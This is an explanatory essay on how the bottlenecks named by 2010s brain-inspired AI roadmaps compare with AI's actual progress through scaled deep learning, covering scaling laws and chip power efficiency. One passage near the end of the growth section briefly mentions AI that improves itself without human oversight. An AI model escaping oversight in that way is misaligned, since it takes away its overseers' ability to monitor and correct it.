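# The bottlenecks named by brain-inspired AI roadmaps of the 2010s, and how they held up

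## The roadmaps and what they forecast

In the late 2000s and the 2010s, many engineers and neuroscientists expected the study of the brain to lead to machine intelligence. The brain appealed to them as a model because it perceives, plans and learns on about 20 watts, and no computer of the time could do the same at any wattage. Some researchers set out to build chips that work like neural tissue. Others wanted to copy a whole brain into software, or to work out the mathematics by which a small mammal learns. Several published roadmaps that set a goal, listed what had to be in place to reach it, and identified the items likely to take longest.

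An item of that last kind is a bottleneck, and a bottleneck argument is a forecast that a goal cannot be reached until someone removes a named obstacle. People still make such arguments about AI, but about different obstacles. The brain-inspired roadmaps help in judging these arguments because enough years have passed to compare the obstacles they named with what happened, and because AI meanwhile advanced by a different route, training ever larger networks on ordinary digital chips.

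Six roadmaps matter most here. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer and was the standard reference for the next decade. Also in 2008, DARPA, the US military's research agency, opened SyNAPSE, a programme to develop brain-like chips that delivered its main result in 2014. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (Hasler and Marr, 2013), written at the Georgia Institute of Technology, planned how to scale up such chips. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, set out to simulate the human brain on supercomputers. *From ADP to the Brain* (2014), by Paul Werbos, who ran funding panels at the US National Science Foundation, set the learning ability of a mouse as its target. *Monte Carlo model of brain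 emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) used the 2008 roadmap to estimate a range of probable dates for brain emulation.

### Neurons, synapses and their imitations

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals and occasionally sends one of its own. Signals arrive on its branching input fibres, the dendrites, and raise or lower the voltage of the cell body, the soma. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the soma fires, sending a brief pulse, or spike, along the output fibre, the axon, to other neurons. Spikes are much alike, so a neuron communicates mostly through when and how often it fires. Hasler and Marr put the human brain at about 100 billion neurons and a mouse's at about 100 million.

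A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another's dendrite. A spike arriving there releases chemicals that act on channels in the receiving cell, letting a small current flow for a millisecond or two. The size of the current depends on the strength of the synapse, which changes with experience. Under one well-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens when the receiving neuron fires just after the sending one and weakens when the order is reversed. The brain stores much of what it learns in these strengths. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to a quadrillion, a tenfold difference that matters when working out how large a machine must be to match the brain.

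Neuromorphic chips imitate this arrangement in silicon. An ordinary computer keeps its memory in one place and does its arithmetic in another. *The Brain of a New Machine* (Versace and Chandler, 2010) explains that to update a single simulated synapse, the processor must send a signal 2 to 10 centimetres to the main memory, and must repeat this for billions of synapses. A neuromorphic chip usually stores each synapse's strength next to the circuits that use it, and many designs do work only when a spike arrives. A network whose units communicate by spikes is called a spiking neural network. TrueNorth, the chip that came out of SyNAPSE, has 4,096 small cores, each with 256 input lines that cross 256 neurons to give 65,536 possible synapses. *BrainFreeze*, a paper on superconducting neuromorphic hardware, compares five large systems, two of which model neurons with analogue currents and voltages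 and three of which calculate their behaviour digitally. What any of these chips can do depends on the synapse strengths that a programmer or a learning rule sets.

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain, neuron by neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished it from simulation. Suppose a system has a state x that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, within a tolerance. An emulation must also run on the same rule f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy could track one exactly. The working standard is that the copy should behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise. To emulate a brain, a team must be able to scan it in fine detail, translate the images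 into a model of its cells and connections, and run that model on a large enough computer.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulating a brain requires little understanding of it. The builders need a list of parts and the local rules by which the parts affect one another. They need not know why a patch of cortex is organised as it is, because the behaviour would emerge from the parts. This assumes scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail the finer workings stop mattering. A programmer can emulate an old computer from its bits without modelling the currents in its transistors, but nobody can do the equivalent for a turbulent fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from the large functional modules of classic AI down to quantum interactions. Most participants in the workshop behind the report thought the right one lay between level 4, a spiking neural network,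 and level 6, which adds the chemistry inside each part of each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

### What each roadmap set out to forecast

| Roadmap | Route | Goal | Bottleneck named | Date forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Scan a brain and run it as software | Emulation of a human brain | Computing power to run in real time; money for large-scale scanning | Before mid-century, if electrical detail of the cells (level 5) is enough |
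| DARPA's SyNAPSE, 2008–2014 | Neuromorphic chips | Low-power machines that scale to the size of biological brains | Power; an architecture that needs human-written algorithms | Chip targets within the programme; two participants expected brain-like systems on cheap hardware by about 2015 |
| Hasler and Marr, 2013 | Neuromorphic chips, with much analogue circuitry | Hardware at the scale of the human brain | Power, for both computation and communication | Chip generations, not years: biological efficiency possible at the 10 nm generation |
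| Human Brain Project, 2013–2023 | Detailed simulation from laboratory data | Simulate and understand the human brain, and derive new computers from it | Supercomputers at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest of 2010 | A cell-level simulation within a decade, according to its founder |
| Werbos, 2014 | Approximate dynamic programming (ADP): learning to act by estimating the long-run value of states | General learning ability at the level of a mouse | Approximating nonlinear value functions of very many variables | 20–25 years or more for the first of four stages; all four within a century only with luck |
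| Sandberg, 2014 | Scan a brain and run it as software | Emulation of a human brain | Whichever of computing, scanning and neuroscience arrives last | Median 2064, quartiles 2053 and 2080, if it ever arrives |

Only some of these roadmaps forecast AI. Sandberg and Bostrom forecast brain emulation, in a report that grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford and that they presented as a first draft. They thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI because an emulation project has a well-defined end, whereas AI lacked any "clear metric of how far we are from success". They also listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. They counted the things a model must track at a given level of detail, multiplied by the operations each one needs per second, and extrapolated the falling price of computing until a project with a fixed budget could afford the total. This gives the earliest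 date the hardware would be affordable, but not whether anyone will have scanned a brain by then.

They argued that progress in each technology helps the others, so work on one can start before the rest are finished. But they also concluded that computing power and funding for scanning facilities were the factors most likely to hold emulation back, which is in some tension with the first claim. Later forecasts took up this second view, the only one of the two specific enough to check.

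DARPA's stated purpose for SyNAPSE narrowed over time. Its original description of the programme, posted by Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's team (Modha 2008, *SyNAPSE*), gave two reasons why computers did badly in messy real-world settings. They were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems, and their architecture relied on algorithms that people had to write. The second reason concerned why machines were not intelligent, not just how much energy they used, and DARPA wanted the programme to produce "useful, intelligent machines". Its later programme summary kept the argument about power but set a narrower goal of low-power computers that scale to biological levels. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) described the purpose as a chip that could handle difficult perception and control tasks while saving energy, with mobile robots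 and remote sensors as likely uses.

In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, Modha (2014) announced that TrueNorth, with its million neurons, had met the agency's target, but added that "we have not built the brain, or any brain here". IBM and its partners had larger ambitions for the hardware. According to Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*, they hoped eventually to fit 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses into a shoebox-sized machine.

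Versace and Chandler went much further. They were writing software at Boston University for a different SyNAPSE chip, under development at HP, and they argued that brain-like hardware would finally make real AI possible. They conceded that a true AI could in principle run on conventional processors, but said it would need a cluster of graphics chips drawing as much power as a midwestern college town. They expected their own system to prove itself by learning, without explicit programming, to find a hidden platform in a water maze, as laboratory rats do. They predicted that brain-like systems on cheap hardware would follow within five years. This was a magazine article by people with a project to promote, so not every claim in it should be attributed to DARPA. But it is the plainest statement from inside the programme that hardware and power were holding back AI as a whole, which makes it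 the version most worth testing.

Hasler and Marr wanted to help designers of neuromorphic chips plan ahead, as Moore's law, the long regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, had helped the rest of the industry. They compared the energy efficiency of digital chips, analogue circuits and biological neurons, and concluded that a system at the scale of the human brain was "quite possible" given further research. They offered only initial thoughts on how such a system would learn, though they granted that any useful one would have to. Their forecast was about size and energy, so a brain-scale machine could meet it without doing anything intelligent.

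The Human Brain Project had the most money and the least settled goal. Its 2010 proposal promised to simulate the brain at every level from genes to behaviour, working up through rat, mouse, cat and monkey to the human, and to use the models to develop new kinds of computer and "genuine intelligence for robots". The simulation would combine data from many brains rather than emulate one individual's. Henry Markram, the founder, said the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. But under the project's grant agreement, the partners would emulate the brain's computational capabilities "ultimately", and they committed to building early versions of six computing platforms in the first 30 months.

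After more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter in 2014 and the board replaced the project's leadership the next year, the goal shifted towards shared data and tools. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review for the European Commission, describes the objective as a digital research infrastructure for neuroscience and finds that the project delivered it. The Scientific American article, a reprint from Nature, reports that the project did not simulate the whole human brain. Both are right, but they refer to different goals. The original goal is the relevant one for a study of bottlenecks, because the call for far larger supercomputers was part of it.

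Werbos came closest to a forecast of general AI. His target was a "universal learning system" that learns to act well in any environment at least as capably as a mouse does, and he expected to reach it in four stages. The learner first treats the world as a plain list of numbers, then exploits spatial regularities such as those in images, then plans over several spans of time, and finally searches creatively among possible decisions. He wrote that companies announcing the equivalent of a cat brain had simulated enough neurons to match a cat but had none of its ability to solve everyday problems. Versace and Chandler, who also took a brain-inspired approach, thought hardware was the binding constraint on progress, whereas Werbos thought it was the mathematics of learning. His paper's long list of unsolved mathematical problems also served as an argument about what to fund, and he regularly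 asked his panels which proposal would do most to bring the mouse-level target closer.

Sandberg's 2014 model has the cleanest logic of the six. It covers emulation only, and it sets the date of success at

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience),

so the last capability to arrive fixes the date and any head start in the others is worth nothing. Sandberg drew values for the three terms from probability distributions 100,000 times and recorded when each run succeeded and which term came last. The spread of dates looks like a measurement, but he warned that the inputs were largely his own guesses. The dates also hold only if emulation is feasible at all.

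### Three tests for a bottleneck

Later sections cover whether each obstacle was real for the roadmap's own approach, whether it limited AI as a whole, and whether the timing was right. These answers can differ for the same obstacle, so a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" would leave out most of what there is to learn.

Whether an obstacle was real for a given approach depends on what happened to the people who took that approach. If engineers building neuromorphic chips kept being held back by moving data, then communication was a real obstacle for them. If emulation researchers had computing power to spare but didn't know enough about neurons to make progress, then a forecast that computing power would be the last obstacle to be overcome was wrong even about its own field. Fast progress in AI by other means doesn't show whether these obstacles were real.

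A route is one way of reaching a goal, with its own list of things that must first be in place. An obstacle limits AI as a whole only if every workable route to AI runs into it. Hasler and Marr, Sandberg and Bostrom, and Sandberg in 2014 never said that AI had to wait until their obstacles were overcome. If AI went around those obstacles, that counts against anyone who read their dates as dates for machine intelligence, but not against them. Versace and Chandler, Werbos, and the founding description of SyNAPSE did make claims about intelligent machines in general, so the same outcome would count fully against their claims.

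Timing is the hardest to judge because several of the forecasts are not yet due. Mid-century is more than two decades away, and the first of Werbos's stages was due between 2034 and 2039 at the earliest. The intermediate steps can be checked now. Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulations of simple mammals one to two decades before a human one, and in 2008 they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately. Hasler and Marr tied their claim to a generation of chips, so the test is how close analogue circuits had come to biological efficiency once manufacturers reached 10 nanometres.

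## How AI advanced instead: scaling up trained networks

While the roadmaps laid out plans for brain-like chips and brain scans, other researchers were getting results from an older and simpler idea. They trained a general network of artificial neurons on examples, using a method called backpropagation, ran the arithmetic on graphics chips, and then repeated this with a larger network. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won ImageNet, the main image recognition contest, with a network it had trained on two graphics cards. Hasler and Marr published in 2013 and Werbos in 2014, so this approach was already known by then.

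### One training step

An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A network has many layers of these units, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters. In pretraining, the main phase of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, without anyone writing grammar or facts into it.

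Each training step starts with a batch of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) usually used batches of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long. In the forward pass, the network gives each of the about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69.

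Then comes the backward pass. Starting from the loss, the software works back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus and finds, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This is backpropagation. It produces all of these slopes in a single sweep, however many weights there are. The software then moves each weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss L:

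w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move. Kaplan's team ran most models for 250,000 steps, or about 130 billion tokens.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter about once, in one multiply-accumulate (MAC), which counts as two operations, and the backward pass takes about four more. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 3 × 10²³ operations. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do quickly because they run thousands of multiplications in parallel.

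### What ten times the computation buys

Kaplan's team trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted the loss against the computation. When they divided the computation well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the computation, about a million times. The gains are small for the computation used, but they are steady. This steadiness mattered commercially because a developer could train some small models, extend the line, and estimate how good a very expensive model would be before paying for it.

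The team also found that the network's shape had little effect on its loss. With roughly the same number of parameters, a network with 6 wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers.

Their advice for spending ten times the computation was to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed it. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

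L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the added loss from limited model size and limited data. Hoffmann's team concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of Gopher and trained on about four times as much text with the same computation. The table applies the formula to a tenfold increase from Chinchilla.

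| Plan | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| Ten times the computation, split equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 |
| Ten times the computation, split as Kaplan and colleagues advised | 385 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.875 |

The equal split removes about 29% of the loss above the floor but less than 4% of the total loss. The older advice produces a reduction about one-seventh smaller.

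Small changes in loss can go with large changes in ability. Chinchilla's loss on a standard sample of web text was only 3.5% below Gopher's, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Scaling laws predict loss well, but finding out what a model can do requires training it.

### How researchers have revised the laws

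The two teams disagreed largely because they ran their experiments differently. Kaplan's team gave every model the same training schedule and used losses from partway through. The loss drops as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run, so an unfinished run looks worse than one planned to stop at that point. Most of their models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters. Hoffmann's team trained a model of each recommended size with 10²¹ operations, and the smaller model, which was the size they recommended, did better.

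The 2022 formula was based on three methods, two of which gave rather different answers: for a 67-billion-parameter model, one recommended 1.7 trillion training tokens and the other 4.1 trillion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts differed from a standard calculation by up to 15%, but that refitting the formula with corrected counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), however, the formula itself often fits the data much worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. The safest reading is that a scaling law is a local empirical model whose slope can change from one range to another, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

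A larger change was in what developers tried to optimise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for lowering the training loss with a fixed amount of training computation. It ignores the computation needed to run the model afterwards, which is large when a model makes many attempts at each problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account. Making k attempts with a model of N parameters takes about 2Nk operations per token, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same computation. Roberts, Cho and colleagues fitted their law to 106 models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more data than the ratio suggests. They then trained some models of this kind, which beat the conventional ones. All of their models had under a billion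 parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for the largest systems.

Developers also added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and the software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size for this kind of training also follows a power law in computation. It is harder to study how to divide computation between the two stages, because experiments on large language models cost too much. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models on human games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would play after reinforcement learning. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computation for reinforcement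 learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In a small mathematics test with a one-billion-parameter language model, longer pretraining was also linked to better results.

Pretraining is still the foundation, but its loss no longer fully measures a model's strength. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as ways of harnessing a predictor trained on a very large body of data. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss forecasts a model's strength after pretraining but does not account for reinforcement learning.

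### Growth in computation, spending and ability

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Growth was already fast in the decade before, and Epoch AI puts the average for AI models since 2010 at 4.4 times a year. A language model that researchers at Johns Hopkins trained in 2010 took about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI, or ten billion times as many. IBM's Sequoia, the supercomputer that Hasler and Marr used as their benchmark in 2013, would have needed about a thousand years to train Grok 4 at the top speed they quoted.

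Most of the increase in computation came from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5 times a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Together, those rates give the roughly fivefold annual growth in computation. Epoch AI estimates that total spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. Versace and Chandler were right in 2010 that AI needed far more computing than anyone had. They expected new kinds of chips to supply it, but companies instead bought enormous numbers of ordinary ones.

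Better methods also contributed, as when Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same amount of training computation. These gains are harder to measure because they don't appear in purchase records. Epoch AI estimates them statistically by comparing the rise in models' abilities with the rise in their training computation. Another approach is to hold the pretraining loss fixed and measure how much models still improve. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* did this in November 2026 for reasoning models with downloadable weights. At fixed loss, their abilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. That figure combines better methods with extra computation after pretraining, and Ivanov was unsure whether it holds for the leading companies' private models.

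By late 2026 many of the tests once used to measure models had become too easy for them. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that companies have since stopped reporting the score because errors in the questions make scores much above 93% impossible. Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Today's models solve science problems and write code. Kaplan considers AI that improves itself without human oversight a danger to guard against now. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

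### What the roadmaps made of this route

Hasler and Marr listed ordinary neural networks as one of three kinds of computation that neuromorphic chips might perform. They traced the approach back to the perceptron, a simple trainable network from the 1950s, called it standard university material, and said its main operation was multiplying a vector by a matrix. They calculated that a neuron with 1,000 synapses needs about 1,000 multiply-accumulate operations per update in an ordinary network. It needs about 11,000 in a network whose dendrites recognise sequences, such as the sounds in a word, and 500,000 if the computer solves the electrical equations for each part of the cell.

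They preferred the dendritic version because analogue circuits could run it very efficiently, and they thought that treating a dendrite as a plain wire wasted most of that potential. This made sense for people designing low-power chips, but the plain-wire version took little computation on digital hardware, which is a large part of why it scaled. They estimated that Sequoia could already run an ordinary network with one to ten trillion connections in real time, more than the 530 billion parameters that Megatron-Turing NLG had years later, but they had no procedure for training one that large.

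Werbos came closer to seeing what was happening. He wrote that some engineers could not learn a usable value function with 30 input variables, while a mouse's brain handles thousands or even millions. He said modified neural networks were beginning to handle "thousands or millions of input variables" in prediction, and that the same designs would work for control. Yet he still expected the first stage alone to take decades, largely because he wanted learning systems that were optimal across a very broad class of problems, with theorems to prove it. Large trained networks come with no such proof. Someone who only wanted a system that worked could have predicted a much shorter timetable from the same evidence.

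### Was the winning route brain-inspired?

Deep learning is arguably brain-inspired, and if so, the general hunch behind the roadmaps was right, however their particular plans turned out. The artificial neuron began as a simplified model of a real one, with weights standing in for synapses. The convolutional networks behind the 2012 result, in which each unit processes a small patch of the image, drew on studies of the visual cortex. Research on how animals learn contributed a good deal to reinforcement learning. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and three colleagues made the case for this influence in a 2017 review, which presented neuroscience as a continuing source of ideas for AI.

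Many of the people closest to the work did not think deep learning closely resembled the brain. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of convolutional networks, told IEEE Spectrum that deep learning takes some inspiration from biology but is "very, very far from what the brain actually does". In the same interview, excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said that many components came from theory, intuition or trial and error. *The Impact of On-chip Communication on Memory Technologies for Neuromorphic Systems* (2018) acknowledges the unmatched accuracy of deep networks but excludes them from its analysis because engineers designed their connections "without any attempt to mimic Biology".

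The best-known argument for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. It looks back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, gained for a while, and then lost to general methods that made better use of growing computation. Kaplan's finding that the shape of a network hardly matters is consistent with this. But Sutton was criticizing "building in how we think we think", meaning human knowledge of a subject, which would not necessarily include a learning rule copied from the brain. He also allowed that modern vision systems keep a few built-in assumptions, including convolution. The essay is a strong argument against hand-designed models of the mind, but a weak one against using neuroscience as a source of learning methods.

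Deep learning does descend from brain-inspired ideas, but that lends the roadmaps little support. Deep learning kept the idea of simple units joined by adjustable connections, which was decades old by 2008. It dropped spikes, detailed dendrites and memory placed beside each circuit, and it learned by backpropagation instead of the local rules that neuromorphic designers took from real synapses. The roadmaps aimed to reproduce the features that deep learning left out, and most of the obstacles they named came from those features.

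## Power

Chip designers named power as an obstacle more often than any other, and Hasler and Marr argued the point most fully. They estimated how much arithmetic the brain does per joule and compared that with a limit that digital chips seemed to be approaching. They concluded that a digital machine on the scale of the brain would use far too much electricity, so a machine of that scale would need analogue circuits.

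The argument uses two units. The first is MACs per second per watt, which is the same as MACs per joule, and higher is better. The second is watts per tera-MAC, the power needed to sustain a trillion MACs per second, and lower is better. A chip that performs 10 billion MACs per joule needs 100 watts per tera-MAC and uses 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per MAC.

### How efficient is the brain?

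Hasler and Marr started with a brain of a trillion neurons running on 20 watts, or 20 trillionths of a watt per neuron. Nobody can count a brain's operations directly, so they estimated how much computation a digital computer would need to match it. Using their dendritic neuron model, at about 11,000 MACs per update, they arrived at 10²⁰ MACs per second for the whole brain. Dividing by 20 watts gives 5 × 10¹⁸ MACs per joule, or 5,000 peta-MACs per second per watt (a peta-MAC is a thousand tera-MACs).

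All the inputs except the 20 watts are doubtful. A trillion neurons is the top of Hasler and Marr's range, and they acknowledged that recent data favoured 100 billion. The usual count today is 86 billion. At 1,000 updates a second, their formula gives about one-ninth of the total they used. The table shows how much the answer changes with the inputs.

| Assumptions | MACs per second | Peta-MACs per second per watt |
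|---|---|---|
| Hasler and Marr's total | 10²⁰ | 5,000 |
| Their formula: a trillion neurons, 1,000 synapses each, 1,000 updates a second | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 550 |
| 86 billion neurons, 10,000 synapses each, 1,000 updates a second | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | 470 |
| 86 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses each, 1,000 updates a second | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 47 |
| 86 billion neurons, 10,000 synapses each, 100 updates a second | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 47 |
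| 86 billion neurons, 10,000 synapses each, one MAC for each spike that arrives | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.02 |

The amount of computation grows with the total number of synapses, so the number of neurons alone matters less. Hasler and Marr pointed out that 100 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each have about as many synapses in total as a trillion neurons with 1,000 each. The update rate matters more. Hasler and Marr defended 1,000 updates a second, even though a neuron in the cortex fires only about once every two seconds, because a neuron must keep up with everything arriving at its synapses as well as its own output, and some of its internal processes last only about a millisecond.

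The estimate in the last row is based instead on one multiplication each time a spike reaches a synapse. It leaves out whatever the dendrites compute, so it is best read as a lower bound. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 200,000.

Hasler herself later cited the roadmap in *Energy Constraints for Building Large-Scale Systems*, but put the target for brain-like efficiency at 1 to 100 peta-MACs per second per watt, 50 to 5,000 times below the roadmap's figure. The claim that brains are eight or nine orders of magnitude more efficient than digital chips therefore depends on the highest available estimate of the brain's efficiency.

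### The digital power wall

Every time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, at an energy cost of

E = ½CV²

where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. A digital multiplier contains a great many transistors, so each MAC requires many of these small charges. For decades chipmakers made transistors smaller, which lowered C and V together and made arithmetic cheaper with each generation.

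Hasler and Marr plotted the efficiency of 32-bit MACs over time and found that gains had slowed from about the 90 and 65 nanometre generations. Floating-point units had become only twice as efficient in eleven years. Efficiency seemed to be levelling off below 10 giga-MACs per second per watt, which is the 100 watts per tera-MAC in the example above. They suspected this was because very small transistors differ too much from one another, which forces designers to make some of them larger and so raises the capacitance. Lowering the voltage further would not easily solve this, because transistors then tend to leak more current when idle. They also expected transistors to stop shrinking at around 10 nanometres, though they warned against underestimating the people who would try to go further.

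They saw that using shorter numbers would save power. A multiplier for two n-bit numbers needs circuitry roughly in proportion to n², so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the circuitry by a factor of about 16. That would reduce power from 100 watts per tera-MAC to about 6. They estimated that the brain would still be 30 million times more efficient.

At the 8-bit wall of 6 watts per tera-MAC, a machine doing 10²⁰ MACs per second would draw 600 megawatts. At 32 bits it would draw 10 gigawatts. Georgia Tech's press release, *Neuromorphic Computing "Roadmap" Envisions Analog Path to Simulating Human Brain*, gave a much smaller figure of a hundred thousand watts or more for a digital computer with roughly human cognitive abilities, and described that as beyond practical limits. At the 8-bit wall, a hundred thousand watts would support only one six-thousandth of the 10²⁰ MACs per second in the roadmap's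 estimate for the brain.

Analogue circuits avoid most of this switching. In the kind Hasler builds, a transistor stores a weight as trapped electric charge. The input controls a current through the transistor, the stored charge scales it, and joining the wires adds the currents. One transistor replaces a digital multiplier. Hasler and Marr put existing circuits of this kind at 1 to 10 tera-MACs per second per watt, up to a thousand times better than the 32-bit wall. They thought circuits modelled on dendrites could eventually reach 45 peta-MACs per second per watt if engineers cut the supply voltage to the 180 millivolts found in nerve cells.

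### A current chip against the wall

Rubin, the 2026 processor from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, makes a fair test. NVIDIA lists speeds in floating-point operations, so the number of MACs is half of that, and it assumes 1,800 watts per processor in some of its performance projections. At 8 bits the peak speed is 17.5 quadrillion operations per second:

17.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2 = 8,750 tera-MACs per second

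1,800 W ÷ 8,750 = 0.21 W per tera-MAC

At 32 bits the ordinary arithmetic units perform 130 trillion operations per second, or 65 tera-MACs, which gives 28 watts per tera-MAC. The next table repeats the calculation for other formats. Hasler and Marr gave only the walls for 32 and 8 bits, and the walls for the other two formats follow from the same rule.

| Number format | Tera-MACs per second | Watts per tera-MAC | Predicted wall |
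|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 65 | 28 | 100 |
| 32-bit, on matrix units | 200 | 9 | 100 |
| 16-bit | 2,000 | 0.9 | 25 |
| 8-bit | 8,750 | 0.21 | 6 |
| 4-bit | 17,500 | 0.10 | 1.6 |

Rubin is 3.6 to 11 times more efficient than the wall at 32 bits and about 29 times more efficient at 8 bits. These figures assume peak floating-point speeds, which real programs seldom reach. Rubin performs only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. At full power, that would be no better than the wall, at 7 to 14 watts per tera-MAC, depending on whether NVIDIA counts a MAC as one operation or two.

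The cooling, networking and other equipment around a processor also use power. By NVIDIA's design figures, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin processors would perform 700 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, which works out at 0.29 watts per tera-MAC for the whole site. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a collection of its findings, puts processors at only about 40% of the power in AI data centres, which would imply about 0.5 watts per tera-MAC. By either figure, an entire data centre now does 8-bit arithmetic for less than a tenth of the power that Hasler and Marr thought the chip alone would need.

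NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site would do 3.5 × 10²⁰ MACs per second, more than three times the roadmap's figure for a human brain. Matching that figure would take about 29 megawatts, not 600. This compares only arithmetic, and a machine that does as many MACs as a brain may not be able to do anything a brain does. Rubin, a digital chip, does 4.9 tera-MACs per second per watt, which is in the range that Hasler and Marr reported for analogue circuits in 2013. It is still about a million times less efficient than their estimate for the brain. If each arriving spike counts as one MAC, the gap is only about fourfold.

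### What moved the wall

The drop from 100 watts per tera-MAC to 0.21 is a nearly 490-fold improvement. A factor of about 3.6 comes from running the same 32-bit arithmetic on newer chips, and the remaining factor of 135 comes from using 8-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic on Rubin. Hasler and Marr's rule accounts for a factor of 16 within that 135, and matrix units account for most of the remaining factor of eight. This split is rough because a chip may draw less than full power when it works in a format it handles slowly.

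They partly foresaw the move to lower precision. They wrote that digital computing was already moving towards shorter numbers, which made it a stronger competitor to analogue, but they doubted how far this could go. With 8-bit numbers, the usual methods for solving the equations of a neuron become unstable, and errors build up wherever a program adds many values over time. They added that engineers skilled in low-precision digital design were nearly as rare as experienced analogue designers.

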